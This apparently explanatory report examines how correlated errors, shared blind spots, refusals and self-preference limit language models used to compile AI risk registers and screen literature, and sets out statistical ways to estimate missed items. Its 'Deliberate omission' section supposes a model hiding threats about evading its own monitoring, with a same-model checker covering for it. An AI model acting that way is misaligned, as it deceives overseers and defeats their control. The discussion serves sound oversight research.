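Imagine a system with 200 threats, so that each model misses 20. With independent errors, the second model finds 18 of the 20 that the first one missed. With a correlation of 0.5, it finds only nine. That is still worth having, but the two lists now look more alike than before, with 171 threats in common instead of 162. The pair of models that agrees more has also missed more. (Capture–recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between two lists, would give too low a total here for the same reason.)

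Two checkers rarely have the same miss rate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. They use it for false claims that two models both accept, but it works equally well for threats that both miss:

share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

A more independent checker isn't always better. Suppose the team replaces the second model with one whose errors correlate with the first model's at only 0.3, but which misses 20% of threats. The share of threats that both models miss is then 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 5.6%, so the team has gained nothing.

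### How closely models' errors match

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and one with 349. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard and 42% on the larger. Choosing among the wrong answers at random would have given 33% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The overlap may therefore grow as models improve. Faulty answer keys could explain some of it, since good models would all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

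A larger panel doesn't help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes, where k is the number of models:

independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

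Adding more models of the same kind could never raise this figure above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 91% of the time.

Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Some of the answers counted as errors were therefore reasonable minority readings, which makes the models look less accurate than they are. But if nine models all prefer the same minority reading, their agreement still shouldn't be treated as nine independent opinions.

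The highest correlation comes from a forecasting study. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate probabilities for 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, and all three overestimated the chance of "yes". Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

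The contrast is probably overstated, because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who gave every question a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no mistaken belief. The human figures also come from a different study.

Pairing models from different developers did little to stop both from accepting the same false claims in a test by Gorbett and colleagues. In the test, 15 open models from five families judged whether claims were true, and the researchers read these judgements from the models' internal activations as well as from their answers. With one way of reading the activations, the error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.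 The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a team would do better to look for an accurate second model than to insist on a different developer.

The table shows what these correlations would mean for two models that each miss 10% of threats.

| Source of the correlation | Correlation | Threats that both models would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 1.0% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, different families | 0.26 | 3.3% |
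| Gorbett and colleagues, same family | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Kohli, nine judges | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Spiro, forecasts | 0.77 | 7.9% |

The last column is only an illustration, because none of these studies asked models to list threats. Judging a sentence is a different task, so correlations on threat lists could be higher or lower. Still, all three studies found that models were not independent, so it would be strange to assume that they are when they list threats.

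These studies also don't establish why the models' errors match. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture, but didn't separate their effects. The argument about shared omissions depends only on the errors overlapping, but the cause matters to anyone who hopes to build a more independent checker.

Reviewers can sometimes detect shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors this way. The rest were consistent mistakes, in which both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. A team could use the same method to look for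 false entries in a threat catalogue by asking whether a risk applies and then whether it doesn't. The method won't find a threat that neither model has mentioned, because there is no claim to reverse.

### Similar ideas from different models

Listing threats is more like brainstorming than answering a multiple-choice question. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests and found that different models often gave very similar answers, sometimes sharing whole phrases. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) extended this to 13 languages and scored answers by how similar they were in meaning. The average similarity was 0.857 between repeated answers from one model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. Using different models therefore closed about half the gap in variety between a single model and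 a group of people.

Such scores can exaggerate the problem, because two answers to the same request will share a subject and some vocabulary even if their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that on about half of the prompts, even answers with different ideas scored above 0.7, the original study's threshold. In a direct count of ideas, the most common one made up 72% of the answers about "change" but only 23% of those about "nature".

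People have more varied ideas than models, and *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) suggests that some of the ideas models miss are good. People's answers tended to be more creative when they fell outside the usual clusters of ideas, while for AI answers this link was weaker or reversed.

Asking models for more ideas helps up to a point. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), larger pools of AI-generated product ideas covered steadily more of the range of human ideas, but some parts remained hard for models to reach. Personas can also help. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' first ideas came from a shared central region, more so in newer models, and that ordinary personas spread the ideas out better than "creative" ones did. Similarly, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia found that models playing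 different people came up with more novel risks for a companion chatbot.

### Impacts in the news that models rarely named

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, tested more directly which harms models tend to name. They collected 91,930 news articles about AI, published between January 2020 and June 2023 by 266 outlets in 30 countries. About 19% of the articles mentioned a negative impact. GPT-3.5 summarised each of those articles twice, once to describe the technology neutrally and once to list the harms the article mentioned.

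The researchers then gave 514 of the neutral descriptions to GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and asked for one negative impact of each technology. They also took two models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, GPT-3 and the basic version of Mistral-7B, and fine-tuned them on about 32,000 other pairs of descriptions and harms from the news. Finally, they sorted all the impacts into ten categories. The table shows six of them, with each category's share of the impacts from each source.

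| Category | News sample | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B-Instruct | GPT-3, fine-tuned | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal impacts | 42.0% | 26.7% | 25.3% | 36.0% | 41.8% |
| Privacy | 16.5% | 23.7% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 9.9% |
| Economic impacts | 9.9% | 24.5% | 33.5% | 8.9% | 13.9% |
| AI governance | 7.2% | 0.8% | 0% | 9.1% | 6.4% |
| AI-generated content | 1.9% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
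| Autonomous system safety | 1.2% | 0% | 0.8% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct come from different companies, but both listed economic harms far more often than the news did and almost never mentioned governance. Neither produced any impacts about AI-generated content, such as the difficulty of telling fake images from real ones, whereas the fine-tuned models covered all ten categories of impact.

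This is good evidence that models favour certain answers, but poor evidence that they can't produce others, because each model gave only one impact per technology. If GPT-4 had listed ten, governance might have appeared regularly. The smallest categories also contain very few impacts, since 1.2% of the news sample is only six. The category boundaries are debatable too. Deepfakes are listed under societal impacts, and some harms from AI-generated content could easily have gone there as well. A lack of regulation is arguably not an impact of a technology, in which case GPT-4 was right to leave it out.

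The success of fine-tuning is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers trained the fine-tuned models on the news and then measured them against it. Fine-tuning also led to more answers that weren't negative impacts: about 15% of GPT-3's and 9% of Mistral-7B's, compared with none of GPT-4's. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the percentages don't describe current ones.

A model fine-tuned on news coverage will learn the gaps in that coverage. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) points out that alienation and loss of agency appear in the research literature but are missing from its news sample, and therefore from the fine-tuned models' answers.

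A later study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), analysed 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries about the negative impacts of AI. Societal risks appeared in 50.6% of them, existential risks in 7.2% and environmental risks in 1.9%. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% of articles versus 6.8%) and environmental risks less often (0.7% versus 2.4%). *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, found that priorities also differed between six countries.

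These percentages measure how much attention risks get, not how important they are. A model whose output matched news coverage exactly would produce little about loss of control over AI, however serious that risk is.

### The Futures Wheel study

Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues make a more favourable case for models in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (2026). They chose four uses of AI at different stages of development: a companion chatbot, a talking toy that answers children's science questions, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and a hypothetical app that matches people seeking assisted dying with providers.

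The study used a planning exercise called the Futures Wheel. Participants write the new technology in the middle of a page and ask what would happen next, then ask the same question about each answer, usually for three rounds. Here, GPT-4.1 mini played six participants with attitudes to AI ranging from alarmed to enthusiastic. None saw the others' answers. The model then separated the risks from the benefits, and another model removed duplicates. The researchers ran the whole procedure 30 times for each use.

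On average, the simulated participants produced between 86 consequences (for the toy) and 110 (for the griefbot). Sorting and removing duplicates left between 27 and 47 risks. For comparison, 42 experts and 42 members of the public did the exercise on screen, some with optional AI help. The experts produced 7 to 17 risks per use without help and 23 to 32 with it.

Other experts then rated the risks without knowing where they came from. They judged 93% of the risks identified by the agents to be systemic, meaning the harm would spread widely through society or markets. For risks identified by experts working without AI, the share ranged from 12% for the griefbot to 100% for the assisted-dying app. The raters found these experts' risks less novel than the agents', but more likely and more severe.

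The agents clearly succeeded if the aim is a broad first list, but the numbers slightly overstate how well they did. Their instructions asked for systemic consequences in the last round, and different groups of experts rated the agents' risks and the human-written ones. Some entries also overlap heavily. Of the 21 risks published for the companion chatbot, at least seven are about worsening mental health or worse mental health care.

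The researchers also interviewed seven senior specialists about the three less mature uses. They found the agents' lists broad, and one mentioned risks that had never occurred to them in that form. They rejected others as vague or as true of any AI system. They then added 19 risks, including these:

- A child might tell only the toy about abuse, so that the news never reaches a school or the police.
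- Children could grieve when a manufacturer discontinues a toy they have become attached to.
- Griefbots could take over funeral arrangements from families and religious communities.
- The assisted-dying app could create a grey market in drugs.
- The app could steer women towards assisted dying where they have little access to healthcare.

Some of these are more specific versions of risks already on the list. For example, the agents had warned of "systemic coercion pressures" on vulnerable people, which arguably covers the last one. But it's easier for a designer to plan for a toy hearing a child disclose abuse than for "decreased societal cohesion".

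Before choosing GPT-4.1 mini, the team ran it, GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 3.3 ten times each. All three models named almost no environmental impacts, even though GPT-5 produced about 122 consequences per run, roughly 40 more than either of the others. A team that used one of these models to check another would probably not have noticed the gap. Only the specialists pointed out that millions of discarded toys would add to electronic waste.

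Running the same model again wouldn't have solved this either. New risks and benefits levelled off after about 20 runs because the model had mostly run out of the answers it tends to generate, though the levelling off could easily be mistaken for a sign that the list was complete. Fröhling and colleagues suggest asking for each category of risk by name, giving the agents different professions and backgrounds, and supplying technical documents. Asking by name should work well for environmental harm, now that someone has noticed the gap, but it can't help with a category that nobody has thought to name.

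People don't reliably catch the risks that models miss. Environmental risks were rare in the news too, and in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), socioeconomic and environmental harms together made up less than 2% of the risks that model developers report. Spiro offers weak evidence, from only five subjects, of a wider link between human and model biases. Across those subjects, the models' forecasting biases resembled those that human forecasters had shown before ChatGPT came out. A human checker who reads the same sources as a model may well share its blind spots.

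### Refusals and softened answers

A model can also leave out a threat that it has plenty of information about. Developers train models to refuse help with certain dangerous activities, such as making biological weapons. A safety team that asks how someone could misuse a biology tool may get the same refusal as an attacker. Models from different companies may refuse the same requests because their developers worry about the same dangers, so trying a second model may not help.

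An outright refusal is easier to notice than an answer that replaces the explanation of how the harm would happen with a phrase such as "misuse by malicious actors". A reviewer who expects that explanation in every entry might then delete the entry as unsupported. The model's caution and the reviewer's check would each have worked as intended, but together they would have removed a real threat from the register.

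A sensitive subject doesn't always have this effect. GPT-4.1 mini produced a long list of risks for the assisted-dying app, including criminal exploitation and deaths from uncontrolled procedures. Those are broad social consequences, though, and models are more likely to resist a request for the steps of an attack.

A team can check whether a model has softened some threats by comparing the level of detail across categories. If the privacy entries describe each step but every entry on biological misuse is a single vague line, a specialist should write the biological misuse entries. A risk register seldom needs the dangerous details, only enough about the route to harm to decide which safeguards belong where.

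### Preference for a model's own output

A model choosing between its own list and a human one, or merging the two, may favour its own. Gorbett and colleagues cite earlier work in which model judges preferred text they had written. In a risk review, the model could therefore keep its own smooth, general entries and drop a human expert's awkward but important one.

A model can favour answers that match its own even if it has no preference for its own style. Kim and colleagues had some models judge others, using each judge's own answers as the answer key. Each judge gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also gave too little credit to more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A model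 checking an expert's threat list could similarly reject threats it didn't know about.

Hiding who wrote each entry may not be enough, because the writing style can still reveal it. Putting all the entries into the same short format should reduce any bias toward a particular style, but it doesn't address mistakes that the models share. To find those, a person needs to read the human-written entries that the model rejected. There will usually be few of them, since people tend to write shorter lists.

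### Deliberate omission

A model might also leave out a threat on purpose. If it has an aim its developers wouldn't approve of, and people will use its list of threats to help decide how closely to monitor it, it has a reason to omit the threats that call for more monitoring. An omission is harder to catch than a lie because it leaves no false statement to check and looks like an oversight. If the checker is another copy of the same model, it may have the same reason not to report the omission.

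For this to happen, the model must have such an aim, recognise that the review affects that aim, and leave out the relevant threats while doing the rest of the work well. Researchers have seen models deceive people in tests designed to bring out that behaviour, so the idea isn't far-fetched. But those tests don't show whether, or how often, a model would do this during an ordinary review.

The omissions in the studies above can be explained without assuming that they were deliberate. It's hard to see what a model would gain by leaving electronic waste off a list of risks from toys. Deliberate omissions would more likely concern oversight of the model itself, such as ways to evade monitoring or weaknesses in the controls on it. A low overall rate of omissions would therefore not be very reassuring if the few missing threats were all of that kind. People who know those controls well should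 write their own list of threats to the controls before they read the model's list.

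## Estimating how much a literature search has missed

Reviewers can often estimate how many relevant papers a search has missed, and most of their methods are older than language models. The methods differ in how much work they take and in which kinds of missed papers they can reveal.

| Method | Losses it can reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Known relevant papers | Search and screening | Collecting a fair set of papers |
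| Citation searching | Search and screening | Screening another batch of records |
| Double screening | Screening | Judging every record twice |
| Discard sample | Screening | Reading hundreds or thousands of rejects |
| Statistical stopping rule | Relevant records left unread | Reading at random after the ranked queue runs dry |
| Capture–recapture | Search or screening | A second, separate search or screening |

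Screening results don't show how many relevant papers the search missed. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) estimates that its screening kept 98.6% of the relevant papers its searches returned, but warns that this figure doesn't cover papers the searches didn't find.

### Known relevant papers

Before searching, a team lists some papers that any good search should find. Afterwards it counts how many the search found, as the MIT team did with its four key papers. This takes little effort and tests the whole process, and the team can often trace a missing paper to the stage where it dropped out.

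For *Existing evidence on the impact of changes in marine ecosystem structure*, reviewers listed 30 important papers, and a search of their first database found 25 of them. Two of the other five didn't match the search words, and three weren't in the database. Adding two more sources brought the total to 29. The reviewers reported this as 96.7% comprehensiveness, but they had adjusted the search words to retrieve the papers on the list, so the search probably found a smaller share of the relevant papers that weren't on it.

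The test in *A global dataset of salmonid biomass in streams* was circular. The known papers came from the team's earlier search, and the final search found all of them. The test could not include any paper that both searches would miss.

Small sets also prove little. If the known papers are a random sample of all the relevant ones, finding every one of them shows, with 95% confidence, that

recall > 0.05^(1 / number of known papers)

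If a search finds every paper in a random sample of relevant papers, the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of all relevant papers it finds is 47% for a sample of four, 90% for 30 and 95% for 59. The sample is seldom random, because people tend to list famous papers, which are the easiest to find.

Teams should score the test by the share of relevant papers lost, not by overall accuracy. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, describe a model that was 96% accurate on 4,496 records even though it rejected all 172 relevant ones. They also recommend that any record a model fails to classify go to a person, and so count as kept.

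A test that uses known papers is especially easy to pass if those papers were in the model's training data. A research agent could list ten famous papers from memory and pass, even if its database query was broken. If the test uses a published review, the training data may also include that review and its list of accepted papers. Huotala and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for the reviews in their benchmark.

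*Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) raises the same concern about its test of data extraction, and notes that OpenAI doesn't disclose which documents it trained its models on. It argues that memory was probably not the main reason for the models' scores, because the human answers required judgement and the models did worst where memory would have helped least. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out that memory inflated the scores somewhat.

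A team can make the test harder by choosing obscure papers, or papers published after the model's training ended. The team can also check the search log to see whether the query returned each paper. For screening, the best test uses records from the new review, which people label before seeing the model's answers. The model's training data may include some of the papers, but it can't include these labels, because people made them after the training ended.

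### Following citations

In backward citation searching, reviewers go through the reference lists of the papers they have kept. In forward searching, they look up later papers that cite those papers. Either method can find a paper that uses unfamiliar terms, is in a database nobody searched, or was wrongly rejected in screening.

Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed research on using language models to decide whether software behaves correctly. They included 54 studies from a database search and 29 more found by following citations from those 54. From a separate check of rejected records, they estimate that screening wrongly excluded only about four studies. The database search therefore probably missed far more studies than screening wrongly excluded, although some of the 29 may have appeared after the search.

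Citation searching assumes that missed papers have citation links to the papers already found. This can fail because new papers have few citations and some fields rarely cite each other. A legal scholar and a machine learning researcher can write about the same AI risk without sharing any references, so it helps to start from papers in each field. The screening work also grows quickly. Checking the references of 50 papers with 40 references each means screening up to 2,000 records, and the papers that cite those 50 add more.

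Citation searching doesn't depend on a language model's judgement, because a program can follow the links in a citation index. It is harder to keep a model's errors out of the screening that follows. Joos, Keim and Fischer (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Semi-Automatic Corpus Filtration in Systematic Literature Reviews*, tolerate a few wrong rejections by models because citation searching can typically recover the papers. But if the same model screens the recovered papers with the same prompt, it will probably reject them again. A person should look at any rejected paper that several of the included studies cite.

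### Independent double screening

Two people judge each record without seeing each other's decisions. If they disagree, at least one may be wrong. They can discuss the record or, to protect recall, simply keep it. The method can't reveal a relevant paper that both rejected, so it works best when the two make different mistakes.

The choice of second screener mattered a lot in Figalová and colleagues' review of the social meaning of gaze. The lead researcher, the assistants and GPT-5.4 each found about 260 of the 316 papers known to be eligible on their own, but the number found by each pair varied much more.

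| Screeners | Eligible papers found (of 316) | Records kept for full reading (of 1,131) |
|---|---|---|
| Lead researcher and assistants | 310 | 647 |
| Lead researcher and GPT-5.4 | 307 | 648 |
| Assistants and GPT-5.4 | 296 | 648 |
| GPT-5.4, run twice | 276 | 548 |

The lead researcher missed 54 eligible papers. The assistants recovered 48 of them, and GPT-5.4 recovered 45. When GPT-5.4 screened alone, it missed 55, and a second run recovered only 15 of those. So double screening still worked when a model replaced one of the people, but mostly failed when the same model did both screenings.

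The comparison may overstate the performance of pairs that include the lead researcher, because the lead also decided alone which papers were eligible after reading them in full. Still, a GPT-5.4 run took far less human time, an estimated 12 to 24 minutes, compared with about 20 hours of screening for the lead and about 27 hours for the assistants combined.

Combining models can also catch relevant papers that a single model misses. Joos and colleagues tested five models from 2024 on more than 8,000 papers, 88 of them relevant. Individual models found between 67 and 86. When the researchers kept every paper that at least one of the best three models accepted, they found 87, along with 167 irrelevant papers. They chose those three models using the same papers, so the combination would probably do less well on a new review.

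### Incomplete reference sets

The 316 eligible papers in the gaze review are an incomplete list. The search returned 5,291 records, and the lead researcher removed 4,160 of them after reading only the titles. Figalová and colleagues then retrieved the full text of any remaining paper that at least one of four screeners kept: the lead, the assistants, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3. All four rejected 209 of the remaining 1,131 records, so nobody checked the full texts of those papers.

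Any eligible papers among the 209 would lower the recall figures. GPT-5.4 found 261 of the 316 papers already counted as eligible, or 82.6%. If 20 of the 209 were also eligible, its recall would fall to 261 of 336, or 77.7%.

The true number may well be smaller. A later GPT-5.4 run, which worked through the records ten at a time, kept 13 of the 209. On a second look at the titles and abstracts, 11 of those were clearly irrelevant and two needed a full reading. But GPT-5.4 had already helped to reject all 209, so the later run could easily have overlooked other relevant records.

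An incomplete reference set also favours the screeners who helped to build it. If a newer model finds a relevant paper that all four rejected, it gets no credit, and a careless scorer might even count the paper as a mistake. The same can happen with any published review used as an answer key. Researchers can address this by properly checking some of the records that everyone rejected.

### Discard samples

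In a discard sample, people read a random selection of the rejected records. Suppose a model screens search results and rejects 9,600 records. People check everything it kept and confirm 200 relevant papers. They also read 300 of the rejected records, chosen at random, and find none relevant.

That sounds reassuring, but 300 is only about 3% of the rejects. A relevant paper somewhere among the 9,600 has a 96.9% chance of not being in the sample. If K relevant papers are missing, the chance that the sample contains none of them is approximately

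(1 − 300 / 9,600)^K

This is still 5% when K is about 95. So at 95% confidence, the team can rule out more than about 95 missing papers, but not fewer:

recall > 200 / (200 + 95) = 68%

Recall could be 100%, but the sample doesn't prove it. When a random sample of rejected records contains no relevant papers, dividing 3 by the number of records read gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the share of rejects that are relevant. Here that limit is 1% of the rejects, or 96 papers.

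To show 95% recall, the team would have to establish that no more than 10 papers are missing, since 200 out of 210 is 95.2% and 200 out of 211 is 94.8%. It therefore needs a sample large enough to rule out 11. With n standing for the number of rejects read,

(1 − n / 9,600)^11 = 0.05

which gives an n of about 2,300, almost a quarter of all the rejects. The reading times below assume the pace of the lead researcher in the gaze review, 57.7 records an hour.

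| Rejects read, none relevant | Relevant papers that may still be missing | Recall shown | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95 | 68% | 5 hours |
| 500 | 56 | 78% | 9 hours |
| 1,000 | 27 | 88% | 17 hours |
| 2,300 | 10 | 95% | 40 hours |

Any relevant paper in the sample makes these results worse. The samples have to be large because relevant papers are rare. *TiAb Review Plugin* (Kataoka, Banno and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 195 reviews that included, on average, only 2.94% of the records, and the share of relevant papers among the rejected records should be lower still.

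Sampling from the whole pool of search results is even less informative. *Accelerating Discovery* (2025) sampled 368 records from a pool of 8,482, using a standard survey formula to set the sample size. Its tool marked only 11 of them for inclusion, so an estimate of recall from this sample would depend on about a dozen papers.

The results of real discard samples are easy to misread. In the review by Mughal and Bilal, Claude Opus 4.8 screened 2,245 records and rejected 2,067. The two researchers judged 207 of the rejects without seeing the model's labels and found one that it should have kept. They report a recall of 99.1%, because the model kept 114 of the 115 records they wanted.

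But those 115 came from everything the model kept and only a tenth of what it rejected. If the other rejects are like the sample, the model missed about ten relevant records overall, and its recall was about 92%. At the upper end of the researchers' 95% confidence interval, it missed about 50, and its recall was only 69%. The researchers report these projected losses, but the 99.1% figure is still a problem because readers are likely to repeat it by itself.

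A low error rate can also mean many missed papers if a search rejects many records. Zabaleta and Lin (2026), in *SciLitBench*, used a group of models to screen a very large set of records. In an earlier test with at most 52 relevant papers, the models had found them all. People then read 500 of the 36,816 records the models rejected and found two relevant papers, or 0.4%. At that rate, the rejects would include about 147 relevant papers. The project found 1,819, so its recall would be about 93%. Because this estimate is based on only two missed papers, recall could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 99%.

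In *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, the error rate among the rejects was 4.5%, more than ten times as high. But only 469 rejects remained unread, so about 21 papers were missing. A team should multiply the error rate by the number of unread rejects before deciding whether the rate is low enough.

Sampling more heavily where errors are likely saves some reading. For *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), reviewers sampled the rejects separately by the model's reported confidence. Nine of the 60 medium-confidence rejects sampled looked potentially relevant. None turned out to be, but the reviewers then read all the other medium-confidence rejects, and the audit added 12 papers to the review. They found nothing relevant in a sample of 90 high-confidence rejects and accepted the model's decision on the rest without reading them. By the shortcut above, a clean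 sample of 90 is still compatible with an error rate of up to 3.3%, or 33 missed papers per thousand rejects.

The discard sample remains more dependable than the other methods when a model does the screening, because it doesn't rely on assumptions about how the model makes its decisions. The sample needs to be random, and its readers need to be careful and not see the model's reasons. The people in the gaze review missed about one eligible paper in six, and tired readers could just as easily overlook the few relevant papers in a discard sample. Having two people read the sample and checking the full text of doubtful papers would make it more reliable.

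### Statistical stopping rules

Many people who screen records in order of likely relevance stop after a run of irrelevant ones, which was one of the MIT team's four conditions. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) tested this rule on data from past reviews. Stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row gave less than 95% recall in 39% of the trials. A later commentary, *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2024), adds that recall could be as low as 53% in the worst 5% of trials.

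The rule fails because it ignores how many records are still unread. If 2% of the unread records are relevant, a team misses 20 relevant papers when 1,000 records remain and 200 when 10,000 remain.

Another old approach is to estimate the total number of relevant papers from an initial random sample. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen calculated how this would perform with 20,000 records, 500 of them relevant, and an initial sample of 1,000. Reviewers aiming for 95% recall would stop too early 48% of the time. Another 29% of the time, the estimate would be so high that they would read all 20,000 records.

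Their own rule works in three steps:

- People screen the sorted queue until relevant papers become scarce.
- They switch to reading the remaining records in random order.
- After each record, a program assumes that recall is still below the target and calculates the chance of finding so few relevant papers at random. When that chance drops below 5%, they stop.

The calculation starts with K, the smallest number of relevant papers that must have been unread when random reading began if recall is still too low:

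K = (relevant papers found so far / target recall) − relevant papers found before random reading + 1, rounded down

With 200 papers found in the queue, none found since and a target of 95%, this gives 200 / 0.95 − 200 + 1 = 11.5, so K is 11, rounded down. The discard sample, which applies the same test to a model's rejects, also uses 11. The program then uses the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the exact probabilities for draws without replacement. The formulas above for the discard sample closely approximate it.

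In the trials, this rule missed the target 3% of the time but saved only 15% of the work on average. A variant that treats the most recently screened records in the sorted queue as if they were a random sample missed the target 1% of the time and saved 17%. This variant assumes that records near the front of the queue are at least as likely to be relevant as those further back.

Confirming that a search has found nearly all the relevant papers takes the most reading when there are few of them. In one dataset of 5,999 records, 47 were relevant. The reviewers would have reached 95% recall after finding 45, with 5,029 records unread. To prove it, they would have had to rule out that three relevant papers were still missing, by reading about 3,200 more records and finding them all irrelevant. The MIT repository has the same difficulty because its database search contributed only 21 taxonomies.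 Showing 95% recall for that search would have meant reading roughly 7,250 of the 9,300 or so unread records, chosen at random.

Callaghan and colleagues want every stopping rule to have a recall target chosen by the user, a stated level of confidence, and no settings whose right value depends on results not yet available. When they wrote, the handbook of Cochrane, which publishes medical reviews, described sorted queues but didn't recommend stopping early.

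The rule by Callaghan and Müller-Hansen doesn't depend on how well the program sorts the queue, because poor sorting wastes time without lowering recall. But it assumes that someone labels each record correctly. If a language model supplies the labels, the rule can only show that the team has found 95% of what the model would label relevant. A language model can also label every record cheaply, so there is less reason to stop early. The last part of the procedure, in which people read records at random, is still useful.

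Some newer stopping rules have no recall target. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) proposes stopping when the evidence is sufficient for the decision the review will inform, and *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) also takes the cost of further screening into account. This approach suits a medical review that averages trial results, since one more small trial may not change the conclusion. It suits a risk catalogue less well, because a missed paper could be the only one to describe a particular danger.

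### Capture–recapture

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and then catching a second batch. The share of marked animals in the second batch shows roughly what share of the population they caught the first time. In *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature searches*, Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996) applied this method to papers in a medical journal.

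Suppose that one search finds 80 relevant papers, a second finds 70, and 56 are on both lists. The second search found 56 of the first one's 80 papers, or 70%. If the searches are independent, it should also have found about 70% of all the relevant papers, so the total is 70 / 0.7 = 100. In general,

estimated total = first list × second list / papers on both = 80 × 70 / 56 = 100

The two lists contain 80 + 70 − 56 = 94 different papers, so about six are missing. For small samples, Spoor and colleagues recommend a correction that the statistician Douglas Chapman published in 1951:

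estimated total = (81 × 71 / 57) − 1 = 99.9

Their formula for the uncertainty gives a 95% range of 94 to 106. They tested the method by comparing a database search for clinical trials in *Diabetic Medicine* with a hand search of the journal. They estimated that there were 160 trials in total, two of which both searches had missed. A later study, *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule when searching*, tested the method across four medical databases as a way to decide when a search is complete.

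The estimate is too low if both searches have the same bias. Suppose that 100 relevant papers exist, but 20 of them never use the words that either search relies on. The first search finds the other 80, and the second finds 70 of those 80. The lists are as long as before, but now they share 70 papers:

estimated total = 80 × 70 / 70 = 80

The estimate equals the number already found, so the search looks complete even though 20 papers are missing. The shared bias made the overlap too large, and a larger overlap lowers the estimate. Spoor and colleagues warn about this error and the opposite one. If one search covers machine learning and the other covers law, they will share few papers and the estimate will be too high.

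The gaze review provides a real test because Figalová and colleagues report the overlap between screeners. At least 316 eligible papers exist, so any lower estimate must be wrong.

| Screeners | Eligible papers kept by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Lead researcher and assistants | 212 | 321 |
| Lead researcher and GPT-5.4 | 216 | 317 |
| Assistants and GPT-5.4 | 225 | 302 |
| GPT-5.4, run twice | 247 | 277 |

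The two GPT-5.4 runs together found 276 papers and missed at least 40, but the estimate of 277 implies that they missed only one. The estimates from the pairs that included the lead researcher look much better, though nobody knows the true total. Capture–recapture can therefore work when a model provides one of the lists, but two runs of one model are almost useless for it. Different models with correlated errors would have the same problem to a lesser degree.

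The method can also help people decide when to stop screening. In *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024) combined several ranking programs with a related estimator of population size. This did well in simulations on several datasets. If language models replaced the ranking programs, shared bias could again make the estimated total too low.

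A second search takes about as much work as the first, but many teams already have a second list. The MIT team, for example, used a database search, citations and experts. It published counts that list each taxonomy under only one of these routes, so nobody can work out the overlap from them. To use capture–recapture, a team needs to record everything each route finds, including papers another route has already found.

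## Testing whether a list of threats is complete

Checking a sample of rejected items and comparing two lists by capture–recapture both work poorly for lists of threats, because a threat that nobody has thought of won't be among the rejected items or on the second list.

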